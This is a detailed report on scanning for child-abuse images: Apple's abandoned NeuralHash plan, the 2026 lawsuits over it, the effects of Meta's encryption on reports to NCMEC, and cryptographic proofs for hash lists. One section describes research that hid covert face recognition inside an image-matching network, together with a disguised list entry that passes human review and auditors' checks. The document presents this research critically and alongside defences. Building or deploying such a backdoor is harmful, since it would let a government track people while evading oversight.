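Apple's safeguards protect fairly well against an attacker who tries to frame someone with harmless pictures made to match known abuse images. An attacker who has NeuralHash can check whether a picture will fool it, but would have to guess whether it will also fool the second hash, which Apple kept secret. The victim would have to save 30 such pictures to iCloud, and a human reviewer would then see that they were harmless. Apple wrote that the reviewer would pass the case to its engineers, and that neither the account nor NCMEC would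 be affected. An easier attack already existed, since anyone can send a victim real abuse images, and this threatens users of every service that scans.

A large number of false alarms would have been a bigger problem, because each one that got past the second hash would have shown someone's private pictures to a stranger. Whether the government attack would work depends on who controls the reviewers, which was also the main point of dispute over the design.

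### The case against scanning on devices

*Bugs in our Pockets*, a paper co-written by some of the inventors of modern encryption, appeared in October 2021, after Apple had paused its plan. It credited Apple with using top talent and doing its best, but concluded that the company had not produced a secure or trustworthy design and argued that nobody could.

They also argue that searching people is expensive in a democracy, and that the expense protects people. In 2020 the average American wiretap cost $119,000, and police had to persuade a judge that other methods would not work. A scanner on every phone would make searching almost free and would search everyone instead of just suspects, so they would treat it legally as a bulk wiretap.

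They also object to the search taking place on the phone. A company's server is a shared space that customers accept terms to use, but a phone also holds notes and pictures that its owner never meant to send anywhere. Phones are also less secure than servers. Apple keeps five-year-old iPhones up to date, but many Android phones get no security updates, so criminals and foreign agencies could take over a scanner installed on them.

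They criticize Apple's own design because Apple could reverse the limits it had chosen. Apple could lower the threshold from 30 or scan photos that nobody was uploading. The rule about two governments would hold only as long as Apple applied it, and two governments can work together. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list. Educated Guesswork, the blog of Eric Rescorla, then at Mozilla, points out that the system was described as a scanner for CSAM but handles the listed pictures as "just images".

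### Apple's promise

In its list of frequently asked questions, Apple said governments could not force it to add other images. It said it had refused earlier demands to weaken its customers' privacy and would "not accede to any government's request to expand" the system.

The design supports this promise by making secret misuse difficult. An official who wanted to find everyone with a copy of a banned leaflet would need two organisations in two countries to submit its hash, and each suspect would need 30 matching pictures. Apple's reviewers did not have the original images and had instructions to look only for CSAM. The official would therefore also have to tell them what else to look for and pressure them into reporting it, and someone would probably reveal the scheme.

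Apple's safeguards still had gaps. Child protection organisations share hashes with one another, so a wrong entry could spread from one to another without a second check. Users could see that the list had changed but not what had changed, and Apple had not named the outside body that would audit it. Auditing the list would not have been enough, since researchers later hid face recognition inside an image-matching model itself. The second hash check and the review would both have taken place on Apple's servers, where outsiders could not inspect them. People would still have had to trust Apple, though less than with a server-side scanner.

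The design offers much less protection against a government that acts openly. A parliament could pass a law requiring Apple to look for other pictures, and Apple would then have to obey, fight in court or stop offering the feature there. Abelson and colleagues give two examples of how Apple had responded to governments before. Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to centres under the control of a state-owned company. In September 2021, weeks after making its promise, it removed a voting app linked to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian app store.

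Neither example involved scanning. But Apple planned to start scanning only in the United States, so the same operating system could evidently behave differently in different countries. This weakens one reply Apple could make, that a change to the list would affect every customer in the world while removing an app affects one country.

A more recent case suggests that Apple would keep part of its promise. In February 2025, after the British government had reportedly ordered it to provide access to customers' encrypted iCloud data, Apple stopped offering its strongest iCloud encryption to new customers in Britain. As far as anyone knows, Apple did not build the access, but its British customers lost the protection. Apple might respond the same way to a government that demanded wider scanning, but that government would benefit from keeping the scanner running, and Apple would already have a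 working system to extend.

### How much would the scanner have changed?

Apple writes the iPhone's software and can send out an update that searches for anything. A government can demand such an update whether or not a CSAM scanner exists, so critics who write as though the scanner would create the power to search overstate their case. But the scanner would have given Apple a working, tested system, and Apple could then no longer have argued that searching phones was too difficult or too expensive.

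That argument can matter a good deal in court. When the film studios asked for Newzbin2 to be blocked, Mr Justice Arnold found the order proportionate partly because BT already had Cleanfeed. A judge could reason the same way about a scanner. This seems a better reason to worry than the possibility that Apple's managers would have widened the search voluntarily.

In 2021 Apple held the keys to the photos in iCloud, so it could have run PhotoDNA on its servers, as its competitors did. Software there would have examined every customer's pictures in readable form. For a photo already on its way to iCloud, Apple's plan exposed less. Most of the objections concern photos that never leave the phone, which the plan did not scan, and photos that Apple might later encrypt so that it could not read them. Apple had not announced any such encryption in August 2021. If it had, it could have presented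 the scanner as something customers accepted in exchange for a large gain in privacy. Instead, customers heard that their phones would start checking their photos, and they got nothing in return.

### Apple changes its mind

Apple announced on 3 September 2021 that it would take more time to collect opinions and improve the features. The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit* notes that the delay came within weeks of the plan's announcement. Apple said little else about the plan for more than a year.

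In December 2022 Apple told *Wired* that it would not go ahead with the plan, and that companies could protect children without searching through personal data. That week it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an option that extended end-to-end encryption to iCloud Photos. Apple could not read the photos of customers who switched it on, but it continued to hold the keys for everyone else.

Apple gave fuller reasons in August 2023. The Heat Initiative, a new American child safety group led by Sarah Gardner, had asked it to detect, report and remove CSAM in iCloud and to make it easier for people to report. Erik Neuenschwander, who was responsible for user privacy and child safety at Apple, replied in a letter that *Wired* published. He argued that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new weaknesses to exploit. He also argued that looking for one kind of content "opens the door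 for bulk surveillance" and could lead to demands to search encrypted messages for other kinds. Apple preferred tools that work for the user on the device, such as its nudity warnings.

This was very close to what Abelson and colleagues had written about Apple's plan two years earlier. In 2021 Apple had answered "No" to the question of whether governments could force it to widen the search. Apple's two positions are hard to reconcile unless the 2021 answer described what Apple intended rather than what it could guarantee. Neuenschwander did not explain which safeguards had proved inadequate, and Apple has not published any analysis that would show which ones.

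Neuenschwander's reasons are strong for customers who have switched on Advanced Data Protection. They are weaker for those who have not, because Apple can already read their photos and could check them for known images on its servers without putting new software on anyone's phone. Google and Microsoft have run such checks for years, and so far the scanning has expanded beyond its original purpose much less than he feared.

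### The case of the survivors

Gardner's group and the survivors who later sued Apple begin their argument with the fact that images of abuse keep circulating long after the abuse has stopped. Known images are also the easiest to detect, and Apple had built a way to find them that was more private than the industry's usual method.

NCMEC received 267 reports from Apple in 2023 and about 1.5 million from Google. The difference comes mostly from how hard each company looks for abuse images, and from Google's much greater volume of public and shared content. These figures don't measure how many known abuse images are in iCloud. Nobody outside Apple can estimate that number, and Apple can estimate it only for the photos it can still read.

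Two women using the names Amy and Jessica sued Apple in California in 2024. They wanted to represent about 2,680 people whose abuse was photographed or filmed, and estimated the damages at $32.8 billion, or roughly $12 million each, according to 凤凰网科技's *躲过328亿美元天价赔偿* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. They also asked the court to order changes to iCloud.

The survivors argued that the missing scanner was a product defect, because Apple was aware of ways to detect known abuse images, its competitors used one of them, and Apple had announced its own and then withdrawn it. They cited internal Apple text messages to argue that the company knew people were likely to use iCloud for abuse images. In January 2026 they described Apple's privacy concerns as a pretext, according to Law360's *Amy et al v. Apple Inc*. Apple answered in court filings that it had dropped NeuralHash to avoid putting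 customers' security and privacy at risk.

### What the judge decided

Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case on 13 July 2026 "with prejudice", which means the plaintiffs cannot file the same claims again. She relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. According to Eric Goldman's *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, she reasoned that a tool that detects CSAM has to review what users have uploaded, so requiring Apple to install one would require it to moderate other people's content, which the law does not let courts do. It made no difference whether Apple had known in general terms what was happening. Apple had not broken its duty to report to NCMEC either, because it had never identified the images.

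The plaintiffs had hoped to use an exception from a case against Twitter, in which an appeals court let a claim proceed over faulty tools for reporting abuse images. Wise found Apple's situation different because Twitter could repair its reporting tools without examining anybody's posts, while looking for CSAM would require Apple to examine its customers' files.

Wise disliked the result. She called the survivors "collateral damage of our ineffective legal landscape" and wrote that if lawmakers want companies to act, they must require it by law. In BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026), Hillary Nappi, a lawyer for the survivors, said the decision made pending legislation more urgent. One pending proposal, by Hawley and Durbin, would let more victims sue.

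A law of the kind Wise seems to want would face a Fourth Amendment problem, which is why American law has never ordered companies to search for abuse material. Wise could dismiss the survivors' claims without addressing that problem, but Congress would have to address it in writing such a law.

Goldman, a law professor, agrees with the outcome but thinks Wise gave too little weight to encryption, which her opinion mentions only twice. He thinks Apple was respecting the idea that people's files are private even when stored online, and that forcing it to scan them would give hostile governments a new way in. He would put the government's own investigation and prosecution of offenders first. But he doesn't think Apple handled the matter well. By building a scanner and then withdrawing it, Apple showed governments and victims that it had been willing to search, and he thinks this made pressure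 from them certain.

Apple never switched NeuralHash on, but within three years plaintiffs were citing it as proof that the company could search iCloud. This is some evidence for the argument in *Bugs in our Pockets* that people will find reasons to use a capability once it exists. The plaintiffs wanted scanning only for its original purpose, so this was not function creep, but a government with another purpose could cite the same proof.

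The survivors' lawyers said in July that they were considering an appeal, and Goldman expects the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to take up the case. In a second suit, filed in February 2026, West Virginia's attorney general accuses Apple of letting people use iCloud to store and distribute abuse images. The state calls this the first such case by a government body. A federal court has sent it back to state court. Section 230 applies there too, but unlike Wise, West Virginia's judges do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reading of it.

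## An experiment that hid face recognition in an image-matching model

An auditor who had checked Apple's list would still have had to trust NeuralHash, the neural network that turned each photo into a hash. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023), Jain, Creţu and two colleagues at Imperial College London asked whether the supplier of such a network could also train it to recognise a chosen person's face without making it worse at matching images or revealing the second purpose.

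A neural network learns from examples which pictures to place close together, so whoever picks the examples can teach it to group all photographs of one person. Many people assumed that an image-matching model could not do this. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* explains that hashing compares images and not what they depict, so very different pictures of the same thing would not match. That is true of PhotoDNA, which measures edges with a fixed formula, but not necessarily of a neural network.

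### One network, two purposes

Jain and colleagues trained a network to find copies of images and, covertly, to recognise one person. They adapted a network that had won a Facebook competition for finding copies, and trained it on a million ordinary pictures from the competition until it placed altered copies of a picture close together and different pictures far apart. To add the hidden face recognition, they also trained it on 100 photographs of the target and photographs of 1,000 other people. The network learned to treat the target's photographs as copies of one image and to keep everyone else's apart. Without the other people's photographs, it might have started flagging every face, which somebody would soon have noticed.

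They trained ten networks this way, each for a different target, and ten ordinary ones for comparison. The targets came from a research collection of about 2.4 million photographs of 8,514 people. To test copy detection, they checked 25,000 pictures against a million others, in which about a fifth had a match. To test face recognition, they mixed new photographs of each target with photographs of more than 7,000 people the network had not been trained on. The figures below are medians.

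| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with a hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Share of copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Share of reported copies that were copies | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Share of the target's new photographs flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Other people's photographs flagged as the target, per million | 5.7 | 82.7 |

Adding hidden face recognition had almost no effect on the networks' ordinary image matching. The networks found about two thirds of the new photographs of their targets, although the rate varied considerably between targets. They found only 0.5% of other people's new photographs. A single network trained on all ten targets still found about half of the new photographs of each. With only 25 training photographs of the target, the share found fell to about a third.

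### An entry that would pass review

A scanner flags only pictures close to an entry on its list, so the list needs an entry close to the target's photographs. Adding portraits of a dissident would expose the scheme. Jain and colleagues found that one entry worked nearly as well as 100, and that it did not have to show the target. Using photographs of dogs in place of illegal images, they slightly altered an unrelated picture so that its hash fell among those of the target's photographs. The altered picture looked almost the same as the original, and the network found the target just as often with the altered picture on the list.

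In a real system the altered picture would be an abuse image, so an analyst who opened it would be right to approve it. This makes the result more troubling than ordinary tampering with a list. Levy and Robinson's jointly audited list and Apple's two-government rule would both stop someone from listing a protest leaflet, but neither would stop this, because every picture on the list would be an abuse image and the face recognition would be hidden in the network.

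### What the inspection covered

Jain and colleagues considered an auditor who has the network and the hashes but not the training images. They found that the average activity in one of the network's last layers was similar for 1,000 ordinary pictures and 1,000 photographs of people who were not targets. The target's own photographs produced a different pattern, but an auditor who did not know the target would have no reason to try them. The number of false alarms did not reveal the hidden face recognition either. When the researchers checked 1.4 million pictures from ImageNet against a list of a million, the ordinary networks wrongly flagged 2,873 per million and the networks with hidden face recognition flagged 2,774.

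The researchers do not claim that the hidden purpose is undetectable, and their inspection was fairly light. They did not try the most obvious check, running photographs of thousands of well-known people through the network to see whether it groups any one person's pictures together. An ordinary network recognises about 1% of a person's new photographs, so a rate of 67% would stand out. The researchers' own test of the finished networks was similar to this check. The check would probably expose a network aimed at a famous journalist or opposition politician, but not one aimed at a private person whose photographs the auditor lacked.

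A company could also count the false alarms for each entry on the list. If one entry kept matching innocent pictures of the same face, a moderator might well become suspicious.

### Who would have to take part

The attacker has to supply the network, get at least one picture onto the list, collect photographs of the target and see the pictures the scanner flags. Jain and colleagues think a government could do all of this if a law let it provide the software. They note that intelligence agencies have tried to access encrypted data before, and cite the suspected American backdoor in a cryptographic standard.

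Most of the protection depends on who sees the flagged pictures. A moderator at an independent company would see a holiday photograph and dismiss it. Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to every flagged picture, perhaps because a law sends them all to a public authority. Apple's design would have made the attack harder. A relative with 45 photographs of the target would probably have passed the threshold of 30 matches, but a second, secret hash would have rejected the pictures unless someone had corrupted that as well.

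### From a research dataset to billions of phones

The network in the experiment raised too many false alarms for any company to use. Jain and colleagues put the traffic on the main encrypted services at 4.5 billion images a day. At the false alarm rate they measured, a scanner would wrongly flag more than 12 million of them. When they used stricter thresholds that cut false alarms to about 700 per million images, the networks still found 65.5% of the target's photographs. Converting the hashes to strings of ones and zeros, as Apple did, also made little difference to face recognition.

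The false match rate that Apple measured was more than 20,000 times lower than the rate at the experiment's strictest threshold. Apple also accepted only identical hashes, which different photographs of one face might not produce. However, each network took only about 30 hours to train on two graphics processors, and the researchers lacked the resources to search for better settings. They regard their results as a lower bound on what a government could do.

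On a real service, most of the pictures flagged as the target would show someone else. If 100 of the day's 4.5 billion images showed the target, the network would find about 67 of them. If every other image showed a face, it would also flag about 370,000 of those. The true number would be much lower, because many pictures contain no face. On ImageNet, where about 17% of pictures contain a face, adding the target's entries produced 0.3 extra false alarms per million images. At this scale, that would be a little over 1,000 a day, though the estimate is based on very few false alarms.

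This is less reassuring than it sounds because an agency that received the flagged pictures could run ordinary face recognition software on them. The hidden network would therefore only have to narrow billions of pictures down to a number the agency could handle. The other people in the flagged pictures would also lose their privacy.

### Proofs about the list

Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) objected that outsiders could not check what Apple's scanner was looking for, and pointed out that the same is true of the scanning that companies already do. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, tried to fix part of this with cryptography. They were not advocates of scanning. Kulshrestha and Mayer had built a system like Apple's and concluded that the technology was dangerous,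 as a newspaper article cited in Kulshrestha, Mayer and Scheffler (2022) records. The 2023 paper describes three additions to a system of Apple's kind:

1. *Outside groups approve the list.* Named organisations certify the set of hashes, so a company cannot quietly add one of its own.
2. *A particular lawful picture is not on the list.* The company proves this without revealing what is on it.
3. *Users eventually learn of false matches.* Someone whose lawful picture the system matched finds out later, presumably after enough time for any genuine investigation.

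Apple's protocol makes it fairly easy to see how a company could prove that a picture is absent. The phone's list stores *αH*(*x*) for each listed hash *x*, where *α* is Apple's secret number, and the phone also has *L* = *αG*. For a lawful picture with hash *z*, Apple publishes *Y* = *αH*(*z*), and anyone can see that *Y* is missing from the place in the list where it would be. Apple could cheat by computing *Y* with some other number, and a standard technique prevents that. Apple picks a random number *k* and publishes *A* = *kG* and *B* = *kH*(*z*). It then receives a random challenge *c* and answers with *s* = *k* + *cα*. The checker confirms that:

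$$sG=A+cL,\qquad sH(z)=B+cY$$

Unless Apple is extraordinarily lucky, both equations hold only if the same *α* produced *L* and *Y*. The answer *s* does not reveal *α*, because *k* is random and secret.

None of the three additions guarantees that every user gets the same list. Apple's plan relied on the published fingerprint for that. *PICS*, a 2026 paper by Goel, Miao and colleagues, proposes a scheme for systems that keep the list on a server. The company publishes a 32-byte commitment to its list, and in every later check it has to prove that it is using exactly that list. For lists of between about 65,000 and 17 million entries, a range that includes NCMEC's 12.1 million hashes, this took 1.2 to 2 times as long as the protocol it was built on and sent 1.6 to 2 times as much data. The commitments also give auditors a record of each version of the list. The scheme is built on a plain private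 set intersection protocol, so adding Apple's threshold would need further work.

These are still research designs. Apple dropped its plan a month before Scheffler and colleagues posted their paper. The code, CITP's *public-verification* (2021), was last updated in December 2022.

### What the proofs rule out

| Abuse | What would help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A company adds a hash that nobody approved | Approval by outside groups | A government may pressure the groups |
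| One user is checked against a special list | A public commitment to one list | The common list may itself be bad |
| Officials list a famous political picture | Proof that the picture is absent | Someone has to think of asking |
| Officials list a leaked picture that few people have | Approval by outside groups | The public cannot ask about a picture it has never seen |
| The supplier trains the network for a second purpose | Perhaps notice of false matches | The proofs do not examine the network |

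Teague and Cohney (2024) illustrate the problem of leaked pictures in *Techniques for detecting known illegal material in end-to-end encrypted communications*, a talk to engineers who write internet standards. Australian police raided the public broadcaster, the ABC, to find the source of leaked files about alleged war crimes in Afghanistan. The files included images, and if police could add them to a scanner's list, the scanner might lead them to the whistleblower.

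Teague and Cohney also describe how scanning could lead to censorship even if the list and the network were built honestly. Someone makes a terrorist image with the same hash as the photograph of the man who stood in front of the tanks in Beijing in 1989, and makes sure the authorities find it. The authorities list it in good faith, and the scanner then flags everyone who shares the photograph. If asked to prove that the photograph was not on the list, the company would be unable to, and the trick would be discovered. But if the scanner accepts near matches, the company would have to prove that nothing close to the photograph is on the list, which is much harder.

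A hash list approved by reputable groups can also contain errors. Teague and Cohney cite an Irish police statement that more than 10% of the images the force received from NCMEC in 2020 were not abuse material. This is only weak evidence about NCMEC's hash list, because the figure describes the images it passed on rather than the entries on the list.

Of these measures, only notice of false matches has much chance of exposing a hidden face recogniser, because people who had shared pictures of the target would start to hear that the system had wrongly flagged them. Its value depends on who decides that a match was false, since an agency that had planted the face recogniser would have good reason to stop the notices.

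### Checking the network itself

Scheffler and colleagues separate trust in the list from trust in the software, and say that technology alone cannot fully establish either. Software is easier for outsiders to check when it scans on phones than when it scans on servers. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, one of the Imperial researchers, told Tech Monitor that an algorithm on the device is "very hard to keep secret", and researchers did extract NeuralHash, although people then used it to make false matches. Researchers could test an extracted network on many famous faces without anyone's permission, which they cannot do with software on a company's servers.

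Official audits are also possible. REPHRAIN's *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention Detection Tools in E2EE Environments* describes a British evaluation in 2022 and 2023 in which the evaluators published their criteria and invited comments before testing any tools. Their main difficulty was reporting results without helping attackers or exposing commercial secrets.

A better safeguard might be to make the training reproducible. The supplier would publish the training pictures, code and settings so that others could repeat the training and compare the results. No company could do this with an abuse classifier, because its training pictures are illegal to share. Jain and colleagues also assume that an auditor could not see the training data, because it would contain CSAM. But their own networks learned to find copies from a million ordinary pictures, so the supplier of a matching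 network could publish everything. Because training involves random choices, results differ even without tampering, so outsiders would need a run that they could repeat exactly. It may be simpler for an independent body to train the network, which would also prevent anyone who wanted to corrupt it from doing the training.

Cryptography may eventually help show that a phone runs the network an auditor approved. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a model's owner publish a fingerprint with a proof that it came from the secret model, or deposit the fingerprint with a trusted third party. A similar scheme could work for phones, but the auditor might still have missed a second purpose in the approved network.

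The simplest defence is to use a hash with a fixed formula instead of a trained neural network. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Separating fact from fiction* argues that perceptual hashing has existed for decades and compares it with antivirus software, but most of that history is of tools like PhotoDNA, so it is little help in judging a new neural network. Jain and colleagues think that hiding a second purpose in a fixed formula would be harder, though not impossible. A fixed formula would also match images less well, since learned networks clearly outperformed fixed formulas in Facebook's competition, and its false alarms might expose millions more innocent pictures. Both kinds can be deliberately evaded, and *Perceptual hashing-based client-side scanning* (2023), Jain's doctoral thesis, concludes that this kind of scanning does not detect known illegal images robustly. A government that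 insisted on scanning phones could still choose a formula like Meta's PDQ, whose code anyone can read, and accept that it would miss more of the altered copies.

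## Meta's move to end-to-end encryption

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, encrypted its Messenger service without adding scanning to users' phones. It had more detection to lose than any other company. In 2022 it sent NCMEC more than 27 million reports, 85% of the total, according to the Eighth Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2026), a Nevada ruling in a case over whether Meta misled the public about Messenger's safety. The drop in Meta's reports is therefore the best available evidence of how much detection a service loses when it encrypts.

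### The warnings inside Meta

Messenger had offered end-to-end encryption as an option since 2016. In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was preparing to announce that the company would extend it across its messaging services. Monika Bickert, the head of content policy, wrote in an internal chat: "We are about to do a bad thing as a company." The message became public in a New Mexico lawsuit and appears in Reuters' *Meta executive warned Facebook Messenger encryption plan was 'so irresponsible'* (2026).

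Meta's staff had already calculated that if Messenger had been encrypted the year before, Meta's reports of child nudity and sexual exploitation images would have fallen from 18.4 million to 6.4 million. IBTimes UK's *Unsealed Court Documents Reveal Meta Staff Flagged 7.5 Million Annual Child Abuse* (2026) adds that a later version of the briefing listed cases in which Meta could not have volunteered data to the police: 600 of child exploitation, 1,454 of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), 152 of terrorism and nine threatened school shootings. Meta was evidently already using its access to messages for more than child protection.

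Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, made a more specific objection that year, writing that Facebook let paedophiles find one another and find children through its network of friends, then move easily to Messenger. WhatsApp was already encrypted but did little to help strangers meet.

Meta says these concerns led it to build more protections before it turned on encryption, according to heise online's *Meta in court*. Davis gave the Nevada court the same explanation for a 2019 internal document that expressed concern. Meta had more than four years to prepare, but in 2023 its employees still expected to lose 7.5 million reports a year. Meta began making encryption the default on Messenger in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024.

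### Instagram goes the other way

Instagram began to offer encrypted direct messages in some regions in 2023, but users had to switch the feature on. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would remove the option, and did so on 8 May. Instagram can now access the text, images, videos and voice notes in direct messages, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* (2026).

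A Meta spokesperson said that "very few people were opting in" to encryption. Sifaoui (2026) objects in *Built to fail* that low use was the predictable result of making the feature optional and hard to get. That seems right, so low use is weak evidence of whether users wanted encryption. The objection doesn't show that Meta had another motive, though. Legal pressure is an obvious possibility, since the announcement came while a New Mexico jury was hearing the state's claims that Meta had endangered children, but Meta has not given it as a reason. Gioino (2026) reports in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* that TikTok also decided against encrypting its messages.

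The decision has since become harder to reverse. On 6 August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm its platforms had done to young people in New Mexico, in addition to the jury's $375 million penalty. PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, reports that his order requires Meta to keep Instagram's encryption off for five years but does not affect Facebook's or WhatsApp's. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the order covers only New Mexico accounts and that Meta has said it will appeal.

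In November 2026 Meta launched Direct, a separate app for Instagram messages. *Meta launches messaging app for teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes it as almost the same as an app Meta launched in 2017. Meta can presumably read messages in Direct as well. So its detection software can now scan a teenager's chats on Instagram but not on Messenger.

### How much of the fall came from encryption

More than half of the fall in NCMEC's reports, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, came from bundling several incidents into one report, which Meta began in March 2024. The full drop therefore overstates the effect of encryption, which it has often been used to measure. NCMEC's chief legal officer told Congress that the 20.5 million reports contained 29.2 million incidents (Souras, 2025, *Testimony of Yiota Souras*).

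| Part of the fall from 2023 to 2024 | Millions |
|---|---|
| Bundling | about 8.7 |
| Fewer incidents reported | about 7.0 |
| Total | about 15.7 |

Facebook alone reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents, even after NCMEC adjusted for bundling. Souras called encryption the "most probable factor" but named two others. Meta had stopped reporting some images that broke its own rules but were not illegal, which accounted for at most 200,000 of the lost reports. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss had also each reported at least 20% less than in 2023, for reasons NCMEC could not explain. Other companies must have reported more, because the net fall outside Facebook was only about 100,000.

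The strongest evidence that encryption caused most of Facebook's fall is that Meta's employees had predicted a similar one. They expected encryption to reduce reports by 7.5 million a year, and NCMEC measured a fall of 6.9 million in a year when the change was still under way for some months. On that basis, encryption accounts for roughly 40% of the fall in the headline total. The estimate is rough because NCMEC did not separate Messenger from the rest of Facebook, and Meta may have changed its detection software in the same period.

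Reports rose slightly to 21.3 million in 2025, but that total includes Amazon's 1.1 million reports about AI training data and 1.4 million reports of online enticement, which were up from 546,000 after a new law required companies to send them. Without those two groups, the total fell from about 20 million to 18.8 million, so the overall rise does not mean that detection recovered. A fall would be expected in the first full year of encryption on Messenger, but further bundling could have had the same effect.

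### What the numbers cannot show

*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of CyberTipline statistics, distinguishes between incidents that are illegal, detected, reported and uniquely actionable. NCMEC can count only the reported ones. Encryption lowers the share of illegal incidents that Meta detects, so reports could fall whether abuse rose, fell or stayed the same.

The lost reports varied in usefulness. Jonathan Talley, commander of New Mexico's unit for internet crimes against children, testified that most of Meta's tips were "junk", and that his officers needed a warrant to look at about 75% of them because nobody at Meta had opened the files. Fallon McNulty of NCMEC testified that about two thirds of such units across the United States had at one time declined Meta's tips because their quality had fallen, according to MLex, a legal news service. She also said that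 quality had improved over the past two years or so. If many of the lost reports resembled the ones police refused, losing them did less harm than the total suggests. But Meta could not choose which reports to lose, so useful ones were lost too.

Biedscheid ordered Meta to have a person review every report of new material involving New Mexico users before sending it to NCMEC. As a result, the police should need many fewer warrants, but defence lawyers could argue that a search ordered by a judge is no longer a private search.

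Global Child Exploitation Policy's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* shows that referrals about CSAM fell in 91 jurisdictions and rose in 88 between the first and second halves of 2024, when Meta was completing the change. They fell 54% in the Philippines and rose 72% in Ukraine. Encryption can't explain that pattern by itself. Messenger's local popularity, users' other online activity and the way Meta bundled their reports must all have mattered.

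Some figures in this debate are unreliable. Davis told the Nevada court that Meta had found evidence of child exploitation in about 319,000 Messenger messages a day. She calculated this by multiplying 3.19 billion, a count of daily users rather than messages, by 0.0001, which the court's order also wrongly gives as 0.001% instead of 0.01%. Her figure would come to 116 million messages a year, more than four times the number of reports Meta sent in 2022.

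### What the police say they lost

The most detailed police evidence comes from two members of the Nevada attorney general's staff, who testified to the Eighth Judicial District Court in March 2024. Anthony Gonzales, an investigator, said that Meta typically took 14 to 30 days to answer a warrant. If the response contained no messages, his investigation took at least two more weeks, and often a month or more. Without the messages, officers often could not show probable cause for a quick arrest or find out whether the suspect had approached other children. During the delay, a suspect who learned of the investigation could destroy a phone.

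In principle, the police can get the messages from either person's device. But Chris DeFonseka, who examines seized devices, said suspects rarely give up their passwords and that unlocking a phone without them is nearly impossible. Children and their parents often refuse too, out of embarrassment.

Nevada had received fewer CSAM reports from Meta since December 2023, and nobody in court offered an explanation other than encryption. But the comparison covered only about three months. In the year before the hearing, about 721 of the 6,773 tips that reached southern Nevada's task force (11%) concerned Meta, compared with 85% of tips nationally in 2022. Gonzales agreed that offenders could use other encrypted services even if Messenger were not encrypted. Apple's iMessage, for example, has been encrypted since 2011.

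Judge Joanna Kishner concluded in July 2026 that Nevada had not yet shown that encryption hindered the police. She refused to make Meta switch it off for minors, because the law the state relied on forbids deceiving consumers, and encrypting their messages is not deception. She found it reasonably likely, however, that Meta had misled the public by calling encryption safe while leaving out the risks its own staff had described, and she barred it from doing so with regard to minors in Nevada. Her findings are preliminary, and the evidence is more than two years old.

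### Reports that a company can check

A company that cannot read messages can still act when somebody who received one reports it. The recipient already has the readable text, so reporting it doesn't break the encryption. The difficulty is that anyone can type a threatening message and claim that somebody else sent it. Facebook's solution was message franking, which lets it confirm that a reported message really went through its service. Namavari and Ristenpart (2025), in *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, set out the general method:

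1. *The sender's phone seals the message.* From the message *m* it computes a key *k* and a commitment *c*, a code that reveals nothing about *m* and that no other message will fit. It encrypts *m* and *k* for the recipient and gives the company only *c*.
2. *The company stamps the seal.* Using a secret key *K*, its server computes a tag *t* over *c* and the sender's identity, and passes both on.
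3. *The recipient's phone checks the seal.* It decrypts *m* and *k* and confirms that they fit *c*. If they don't, it rejects the message, so nobody can send a message that the recipient could not report.
4. *The recipient may report.* The phone sends *m*, *k*, *c* and *t* to the company.

The company then makes two checks:

$$\text{Verify}_K\bigl((\text{sender},c),\,t\bigr)=1,\qquad \text{VerC}(m,k,c)=1$$

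The first check confirms that this sender's commitment passed through the company's server. The second confirms that the reported message is the one inside it. Messages that nobody reports remain private. Facebook's first version had a flaw at the third step that let a sender send messages that could not be reported. Researchers have since designed provably secure versions.

Ordinary franking works poorly for reporting grooming, because grooming is a conversation and franking covers only the messages a person received. If a girl tells a man that she is 12 and he then asks her for a picture, she can prove that he made the request but not that she had told him her age. She also cannot prove that her message reached him before he wrote his. A dishonest reporter could also leave out messages that change the meaning of the rest.

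Namavari and Ristenpart propose a fix that needs very little storage. The server keeps two counters for each person, one for messages sent and one for messages received, and stamps every event with their current values. The man's phone confirms that it received the girl's message, so she can report her own words as well as his. The counters show that her message arrived before he asked, and they show how many messages the report leaves out. The company never learns what the missing messages contained.

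None of this helps with offenders who trade images, or with children who never report anything.

### Patterns, public pages and limits on contact

A service can still find a lot of abuse when its messages are end-to-end encrypted. WhatsApp's messages are, yet Global Child Exploitation Policy lists WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram as the three platforms that sent the most reports in 2024. WhatsApp's reports must come mainly from user complaints and from content that encryption does not cover, such as profile and group pictures. The number of reports does not show how much WhatsApp misses.

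Meta can also look for the behavioural signals that Levy and Robinson described, since it still knows which accounts contact which. Davis testified that Meta had done extensive work of this kind before it encrypted Messenger. Such signals seldom give the police enough for an arrest. They also depend on Meta keeping detailed records of who talks to whom, and a journalist's source might fear those records almost as much as a company reading the messages.

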